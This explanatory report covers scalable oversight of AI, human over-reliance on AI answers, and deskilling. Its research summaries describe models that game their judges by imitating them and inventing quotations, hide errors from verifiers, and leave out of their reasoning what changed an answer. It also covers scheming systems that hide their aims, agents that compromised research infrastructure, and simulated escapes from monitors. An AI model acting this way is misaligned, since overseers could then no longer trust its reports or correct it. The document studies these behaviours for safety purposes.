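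| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (no clear effect) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (no clear effect) |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

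In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism itself. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage and the judge tended to accept the criticism without checking it. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

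A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the programming tests, giving the judge a second adviser instead of a critic didn't close the gap. Adding more judges may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

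### When the stronger system learns to fool the judge

These experiments tested judges on finished models. Oversight is harder when a judge's verdicts also train the stronger model, because training then rewards whatever the judge accepts, including convincing mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They kept the right answers out of this training but could use them to see when the judge was wrong.

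Without a critic to challenge it, the model soon learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, these appeared in about 90% of its answers. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers also trained a critic to attack each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the right answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because on questions with no known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

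The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though a subtle error may take longer to explain. They think that without such restrictions, debaters will by default learn to manipulate the judge.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to fool, and the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. When the solver could answer the criticism, the judge did better and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge. An extra round of debate can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, but these two models were fairly close in ability. Mathematics also has definite answers, and the researchers expect judges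 to find it harder to tell sound from persuasive reasoning on questions of value.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the gap more directly. They rated models with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. The models then played four games in which an overseer tried to catch or resist another system. They also calculated what would happen if people bridged a large gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages that each work 90% of the time would all work only 59% of the time if their failures are independent.

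| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The estimates are lower still for stronger systems. Debate appears to do best, but a judge choosing between the two sides at random would be right about half the time. More encouragingly, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading judges. In the code game, however, the attackers improved faster than the overseers. Engels and colleagues used models that are now old, so the trends matter more than the exact figures. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens. Google DeepMind's strategy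 therefore uses AI systems to help oversee other AI systems.

### Training a system to write answers that others can check

A model can also learn to make its own answers easier to check, but this takes deliberate training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge.

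They then trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier. On some problems, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. On others, it played a "sneaky" role and earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Between rounds, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A perfect verifier would have two properties:

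- **Completeness:** it accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover.
- **Soundness:** it rejects every wrong solution, even one that a prover designed to fool it.

As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore makes honest work easier to check and also produces a system that is good at hiding mistakes.

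Training a model to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a model trained this way got 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoided the loss by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests with small models, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a single model trained to do both got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

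A legible solution lets people check an answer if they can confirm every step, but it may not describe how the system found that answer. The translator, for example, writes its explanation after another model has already chosen the answer. For a school mathematics problem, that doesn't matter if the steps are valid. But if an AI system recommends an energy plan, arguments that look sound may leave out the consideration that decided the recommendation, and people may be unable to tell.

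### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may also try to train a strong model on a weaker teacher's judgments and hope that it becomes better than the teacher. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalisation test whether this can work by using weaker AI models in place of human teachers, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains.

A model can become more accurate than the person who labeled its training data. Suppose a doctor labels thousands of scans and gets 80% of them right, with the mistakes scattered at random. Most of the labels are then correct for any kind of scan, so a model that learns the general pattern and ignores the scattered exceptions can be right more than 80% of the time. But if the doctor misreads nearly every scan of a patient with a metal implant, those mistakes also form a pattern, and the model may learn it too.

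In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. Their method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. The trained model came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was clearly better than the model that supplied the labels but worse than GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

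This gives us more reason to trust the training method, but it does not verify any particular answer. The researchers could measure the improvement only because they had the correct answers. On a question that people cannot settle, they would see the strong model disagree with its teacher but could not tell whether the strong model was right.

### Reading a system's reasoning and its internal workings

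Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can sometimes detect problems by reading it. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, it occasionally wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

The absence of such a remark proves little. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a note that an expert thought the answer was C. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but these results show that a model can write several paragraphs of plausible reasoning and leave out what changed its answer.

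Shah and colleagues warn that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor finds something suspicious, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. A model's written reasoning is more informative when developers have not trained the model to make it look good.

Interpretability researchers instead look inside the network. In 2025, another team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. Someone reading only that explanation would have had no reason to doubt it, but the internal evidence showed that it was false.

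In the scan example, the same kind of work might show that the software had reacted to a mark left by the scanner, which would give the doctor a specific reason to ignore the flag. If the researchers found that it had reacted to the patch itself, the doctor could be more confident in the flag but would still not know whether the patch was cancer.

Some researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts something from a network's internal activity, such as whether the network is giving an answer that it represents as false. They have to train the probe on cases where they already know the truth, so, as with any track record, its reliability on harder questions is uncertain. Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only deception and would miss honest mistakes.

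## Handing over work that nobody can check

Critics, debates and probes all depend on a person, or a system that people already trust, to look at the results and decide what to do. AI systems may eventually work too fast, and on questions too hard, for anyone to do this. The most important case is safety research, which includes finding out whether people can trust the next AI system and deciding when to build it. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that people may have little choice but to hand this work to AI systems, and asks how they could do so with less risk.

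### Why refusing may become too costly

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. If 100 researchers spent eight hours a day checking the results, they would have less than five minutes for each task. The company could slow its agents down until people could keep up, but a rival that didn't would pull ahead.

Developers can also get work from a system they don't trust by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. This approach, known as AI control, is meant to prevent serious harm even if the system is trying to cause it. Greenblatt expects control to become infeasible once systems are capable enough, and developers would then have to trust the system or do without it.

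Companies can stop some work when they see a danger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company paused part of its training for two weeks after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it also restricted work on its Astra models. The computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in the following week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.

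The argument from competition is a prediction about companies and governments, and gives no reason to think that handing over work is safe. It would be much weaker if they agreed to slow down together. Greenblatt would much prefer that, and mentions a pause of several decades for human research as an alternative, but thinks it would be harder to achieve.

A company could also hand over only part of the work, letting AI systems design and run experiments while people choose which research to pursue. Under full deference, the systems would do nearly all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside dangers such as reckless rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. If their aims were wrong, people could not reliably stop them. Greenblatt would still want the systems to accept correction and shutdown, and to leave long-term choices about values to people.

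A company could drift from partial to full deference without deciding to. Researchers with five minutes to check each task might still approve every result, but they would no longer notice if the AI agents were sabotaging the work.

### Deferring to the weakest system that can do the work

Greenblatt proposes handing work over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, roughly at the level of top human experts. The main reason is the risk of scheming, where a system pretends to share people's aims while secretly pursuing its own. More capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to catch. Weaker ones are easier to oversee on any given task and would be less able to seize power if the developers had misjudged them.

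A more capable system would finish the safety research sooner, but the gain may be limited, because even systems no cleverer than top experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people, and people would still need months to prepare. Suppose the preparation takes 90 days and the research would take a human team 600 days. The whole project would take 120 days with a system 20 times as fast as the team, and about 91 days with one 500 times as fast. Making the system 25 times faster therefore saves only about a quarter of the time. The weaker system could also spend some of its time investigating whether building a stronger one would be safe.

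The proposal requires a system that is good enough for the work but not yet dangerously powerful, and there may be no such system. Top human experts can learn a new field from very little data. If safety research requires this ability, a system that had it could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Greenblatt guesses that the work doesn't require this ability but is not confident.

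Commercial pressure may also produce AI systems with the wrong mix of abilities. Customers reward results they can check quickly, such as working software, but they can't quickly check whether a system has good judgment about long-term strategy. The market also wouldn't eliminate scheming systems, because a system that is hiding its aims will try to please its customers.

### Whether each generation can improve the next

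The first system would not have to be perfect if each system made its successor more trustworthy than itself. Greenblatt calls this condition a "basin of good deference". Later systems would correct small flaws, much as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the centre after a small push, but a large enough flaw would not be corrected. To stay in the basin, the systems need good aims and enough wisdom and competence to avoid disastrous mistakes. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not confident about how it works or how hard it is to get into.

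Critics reply that small errors will compound over the generations. A simple model shows what would prevent this. Let dₙ measure how far the aims of generation n have drifted from what people intended. Each generation adds one unit of new error and passes on a share r of the drift it inherited, having found and fixed the rest:

dₙ₊₁ = r·dₙ + 1

Suppose the drift starts at zero and that disaster follows once it exceeds 5 units.

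| Share of inherited drift passed on (r) | Drift after 5 generations | Drift after 20 generations | First generation above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | Never |
| 90% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 7th |
| 100% (no correction) | 5.0 | 20.0 | 6th |
| 110% (errors feed on themselves) | 6.1 | 57.3 | 5th |

The critics are wrong if they mean that errors inevitably compound without limit. But weak correction does little good. In this model, systems that fix a tenth of the drift they inherit delay the disaster by only one generation. They have to fix at least a fifth of it every time to stay safe indefinitely.

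Supporters of handing over this work think strong correction is possible because each step is small. A system that can do three months of research without help would create one that can do six months, which would create one that can do a year. Developers could also use a varied group of systems, so that some would detect others' errors.

However, a system can correct only the errors it recognises. If its idea of honesty is slightly wrong, it will test its successor against that idea and find nothing wrong. The successor then inherits the full error, and adding more systems that share it doesn't help. A well-intentioned system can also fail through poor judgment. It may behave well on familiar research but judge badly when it has to decide whether the next system is safe to build.

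Scheming is even harder to correct because, as Shah and colleagues warned, penalising suspicious behaviour may teach a system to hide it. Developers could use one detector during training and reserve another to check whether the scheming has stopped or is just hidden. That works only if the second detector doesn't miss the same things as the first.

A recent study suggests when AI agents can correct one another's research. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, reports that more than 40 researchers followed 936 agents for 12 weeks as they did AI research and criticised one another's work. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigour, and agents often retracted their own mistaken claims in public. But when reviewers relied only on a paper's text, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked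 errors in the code. Running the code exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed. Stronger models will probably make fewer such errors, but a plan for managing the risks of the next AI system has no code that a reviewer can run to see whether the plan works.

Staying in the basin also takes extra effort, which Greenblatt calls a tax and measures against the effort spent on making systems more capable. The tax could be close to zero or more than ten times that effort. At ten times, a company with a fixed amount of computing power would have only an eleventh of it left for capability, while a rival that made no such effort could use all of it. The careful company would need a head start, or its systems would have to gain time in other ways, for example by helping to negotiate an agreement with the rival.

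### What the 90% estimate assumes

Greenblatt estimates a ">90%?" chance (question mark in the original) that the systems would manage the risks successfully, given a good start and a small or moderate lead over other dangers, such as one month. This is a personal judgment, and there are no data on earlier handovers to support it.

The discussion mostly makes the large assumption that developers have already ruled out scheming and anything else that could make tests badly misleading, such as systems behaving differently because they know they are being tested. Greenblatt thinks that if a developer is careful and has months to spare, most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. On the path companies are likely to take by default, somewhat more of the risk comes from systems that lack the necessary alignment (aims that match what people intend), wisdom or competence.

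The overall chance of success is therefore lower than the estimate. If the chance of a good start were 70%, the chance of success after a good start were 90%, and a bad start always led to failure, the overall chance would be 63%. Greenblatt gives no overall figure and says he is very uncertain how to estimate one.

Greenblatt also warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks". Testing depends on human judgment and labour, which AI cannot easily speed up until people can trust it. Doing the work in a few months would probably be a mess, while having a few years would make it much easier. Greenblatt still thinks a rushed handover would probably be the best option left if nobody could gain more time, because the next company to reach the same point might be more reckless.

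Even a trustworthy system might not help a reckless company much. The company could ignore the system's advice to slow down or order it to work as fast as possible. An honest system might also tell employees that their company was behaving dangerously, which would give the company a reason to train the honesty away.

### Outsourcing a problem one does not understand

People who don't understand alignment may be unable to tell whether an AI system has made progress on it. If a panel of experts wrongly believes that a danger is small and grades an AI system's essays on the subject, it will tend to reward reassuring ones, and the system will learn to reassure. Hiring another expert as a check doesn't solve the problem, because the panel then has to judge that expert.

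Hardwig's layperson was in a better position than someone deciding whether to hand all of safety research over to AI. A patient who knows no medicine can choose a surgeon by asking how earlier patients fared, but nobody has ever made this handover, so there are no past results to check.

Defenders answer that developers should train a system to improve its views as careful people do, rather than to copy the views people hold now. Developers could test whether it revises its views by the right amount when given new evidence. If it does so reliably, it might correct the panel's mistake after enough research. The main dispute is whether it would still revise its views this well on questions where nobody can supply a correct answer.

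Greenblatt suggests several relevant tests. Developers could withhold the results of a field that people understand well, such as string theory, and see whether the system makes sensible progress from an early starting point. They could compare its work with unpublished human safety research. They could also weaken the human feedback used in training and measure how much worse the system becomes. If its behaviour barely changes, that is some reason to hope it will still work well on tasks where even the best available feedback is poor.

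The tests could be large. People who planned to leave the systems to work for five months could first run a one-month trial project, in which fast systems might do years' worth of human work. But in some fields, people would need many months or even years to judge the result, which would use up the time that handing over the work was meant to save.

The outsourcing objection is strongest against handing over everything at once. A person who could not have invented an attack on a proposed safety method may still be able to see that the attack works. People can hand over work with results they can check in this way now, and they will be able to judge more of the remaining work as they understand alignment better. The objection is therefore a reason to continue human research alongside the AI systems' work, even if people do it much more slowly.

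### When the risk is worth taking

The Total Trust results applied only to advisers whose decisions serve the values of the person deferring. When it is uncertain whether an AI system shares people's aims, the decision depends on the stakes. Suppose handing over gains 1 if the system shares people's aims and loses 20 if it does not, while refusing gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance that its aims differ, handing over pays on average only if

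(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 > 0, which gives p < 1/21, or about 4.8%

A 90% chance of success would not be enough at these stakes. If every failure came from differing aims, a 10% risk would give an average loss of 1.1. The gain and loss are illustrative, and someone who thought they were equal would accept any risk below 50%. But permanently losing control of AI could be far worse than 20 times the benefit of finishing safety research sooner.

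Competition changes the calculation because refusing may also lead to losses. If the average loss from refusing is 5, perhaps because a reckless rival would take the lead, handing over becomes the better choice at any risk below 6/21, or about 29%. The system is no safer than before, but refusing has become worse, so an agreement between rivals could do as much good as a better test.

Waiting is often a third option. Suppose a year's work would cut the risk from 10% to 3%. Handing over would then gain 0.37 on average instead of losing 1.1. Even if a rival might cause the full loss of 20 during that year, waiting would be better than handing over now as long as the chance of that loss was below about 7%.

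Some safety researchers prefer to ask whether the AI systems would be at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they would replace. The comparison is useful because human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. But it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, since both options could be too risky. Thousands of copies of one AI system may also vary less than people do.

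### What evidence could put the risk below 4.8%

By the 3/n rule, people would need about 63 independent handovers without a failure to support the claim that the risk per handover is below 4.8%. They cannot collect such a record, because even one failure could be a catastrophe.

A system's record on smaller tasks is much easier to collect but doesn't provide the same evidence. Diagnostic software can make a mistake on any new scan, but whether a system shares people's aims isn't decided separately for each task. A system waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its own aims could complete its first 10,000 tasks perfectly.

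A test can still lower the risk if systems with different aims often fail it. Suppose every system with the right aims passes, and the chance that a system's aims differ is 20% before testing, or odds of 1 to 4. To meet a limit of 1 in 21, or odds of 1 to 20, the test can let through at most a fifth of the systems with different aims. If the chance starts at 50%, the test can let through at most one in 20.

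Developers could measure this by training systems to have hidden aims and counting how many the test catches. If it caught all of about 60 such systems, that would be evidence that it misses fewer than 5%. But as with the flaws that researchers plant to test critics, a hidden aim that a developer chose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Greenblatt also suggests offering a system an apparently safe chance to break the rules. Such traps could catch many crude failures but would work poorly on a system that recognised them. Greenblatt expects tests of behaviour to help developers improve their systems but doubts that the tests will give a high level of assurance. Evidence from inside the network could help, since a system's internal workings might be harder to disguise than its behaviour.

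### How far the handover has gone

OpenAI's figures show that it delegates extensively to AI agents but does not fully defer to them. By September 2026, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

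OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel under the same title, measured how much the agents' performance varied across tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Some of the rise may be due to researchers delegating different tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

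By October, each researcher was using the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agents' time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. With eight-hour working days, that is nearly 46 hours of work, so a researcher who spent a full day only checking it would have about ten minutes for each hour of the agents' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. It also reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing employees moved to that work.

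Most of the ideas behind new models still come from people, but AI contributes more than it did. Infobae reports that researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that a main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. But one researcher had no confidence that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas for much longer.

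## How people fall into accepting answers unchecked

Most people who stop checking a system's answers never decide to stop. They check carefully at first, find little wrong and gradually check less. Their reliance can keep growing even if the system gets worse. A company can also drift into full deference without deciding to.

### Why checking declines

Suppose an analyst uses an AI system that gets one answer in 100 wrong. Checking an answer takes six minutes and catches four out of five errors, so the analyst spends an average of 12.5 hours checking for each error found. If a new version gets only one answer in 1,000 wrong, that rises to 125 hours. Unless mistakes do serious harm, it is sensible to check less.

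But the analyst also learns the error rate from these checks. Among 1,000 answers from the first version, about ten are wrong. An analyst who checks only 100 of them has about a 45% chance of finding no errors, and may take the clean result as a reason to check even fewer next time. If the error rate then doubled, another 100 checks would still have about a 20% chance of finding nothing. Meanwhile, more than nine in ten of the errors enter the analyst's work undetected.

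People also check less well when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as luggage screeners do. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Automation bias takes two forms. A doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it, and an error of commission by ordering a biopsy because the software marked a patch that the other evidence suggests is harmless. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied errors of omission in a simulated cockpit. Participants noticed far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when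 it varied. This happened only when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as hospital doctors and office workers nearly always do.

In everyday use, most people don't check AI answers. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite a figure of less than 1% for the share of people who click through from Google's AI summaries to a source. Many of those searches probably didn't need a check, so the figure doesn't measure how often skipping one was a mistake.

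### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

An AI system that always gives an answer may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

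In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, all of them wrong. This time people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of them correctly. The experiments therefore measure what people do when a wrong answer is available, not how often AI misleads people in ordinary life.

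In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows results as percentages of all six questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
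| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| No confidence ratings | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer appeared without a request | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, access to AI cut overall accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have missed questions they would have got right without it. Yet the confidence of people with AI was higher, at 75.9 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.6 for those without it.

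Money made people slightly more careful. In the experiment without confidence ratings, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. An answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages in the table, a participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but they found no evidence that it did.

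They argue that this cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That does not follow, because participants had little way of knowing how bad the tool was. Someone whose usual chatbot answers most film questions correctly has some reason to expect the same from another one. The mistake was to extend that trust to an unfamiliar system and an unusually hard kind of question. The experiments also do not show how people behave when the AI is usually right, in which case answering more often would be an improvement.

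In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They varied the AI's accuracy without telling participants. Accurate advice helped people cope with time pressure and gain more from incentives, while faulty advice made them less accurate in every condition. People were more likely to surrender if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability.

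### When people reject good advice instead

People can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, such as predictions of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

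Other experiments found the reverse. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Laypeople generally gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

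These findings are compatible because people respond to the errors they see. Aversion tends to appear when someone sees the machine make a mistake and has another judgment to turn to, usually their own. People tend to show automation bias when they can't see the errors, are busy, or have no answer of their own. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people given advice usually move only about a third of the way towards it. But many of their participants probably had no opinion about a minor detail in a film to compare with the AI's answer.

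The same person can reject good help from an AI and accept its errors. A lawyer who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may refuse its help with a contract that it would have read better than the lawyer did. The same lawyer may later accept a long memo with a subtle error on page 30 and trust the system more afterwards, because nothing seemed to go wrong. Losing trust in a system after seeing it make mistakes therefore offers little protection when people cannot check its answers, since they seldom find out about the mistakes.

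People can also miss out on better answers by using AI too little. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites an experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did better than they did. The physicians may have distrusted its answers or not known how to get good ones.

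### Whether explanations make people more careful

An explanation might make an AI's answer easier to check, but it can also reassure people enough that they don't check it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same with language models, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

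In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to find the way out of a maze with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. De Jong concludes from this study that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against what they expect to gain from it.

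By that standard, a highlighted route through a maze and an input that makes a faulty program crash are both good explanations. Three fluent paragraphs on why an energy plan will succeed are a poor explanation, because they are at least as hard to check as the recommendation itself.

Lack and colleagues argue that a language model that displays its reasoning looks like a thinking expert and therefore worth deferring to. They cite evidence that even a random explanation can increase trust. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for their reasons, and want AI literacy training to warn against it. Their paper contains no new experiment, and they accept that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. People who followed their advice would also miss the contradictions that displayed reasoning sometimes contains, and contradictions made people more careful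 in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People who leave a task to a machine also stop practising it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mainly concerned industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and operators have to use them in the most unusual conditions.

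Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it and judge whether it is doing the job properly. The best systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Operators at the time had learned to do the work by hand, but their successors might not, so reliance on automation could build up over generations.

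### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was used.

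The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

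The doctors may have come to depend on the software's marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. But their own comparison was not randomised, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, around the time the centres introduced AI. The suspension freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

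Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises the same concern about the patients and adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones barely changed. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, as one would expect if their early figures had been unusually good by chance.

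After the change, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it before the change. Deskilling could explain this if the software made up for only part of the lost skill, but so could a shift in patients or workload. If deskilling is the cause, trials that compare AI with doctors who already use it on other days will overstate its benefit.

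Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a lower detection rate without AI is not a reason to give up the software. In a letter published under the study's title, they suggest that doctors whose software reliably spots growths may shift their attention to other work, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is off or wrong. Such a shift is possible, but the Polish study found no improvement elsewhere that would make up for the missed adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

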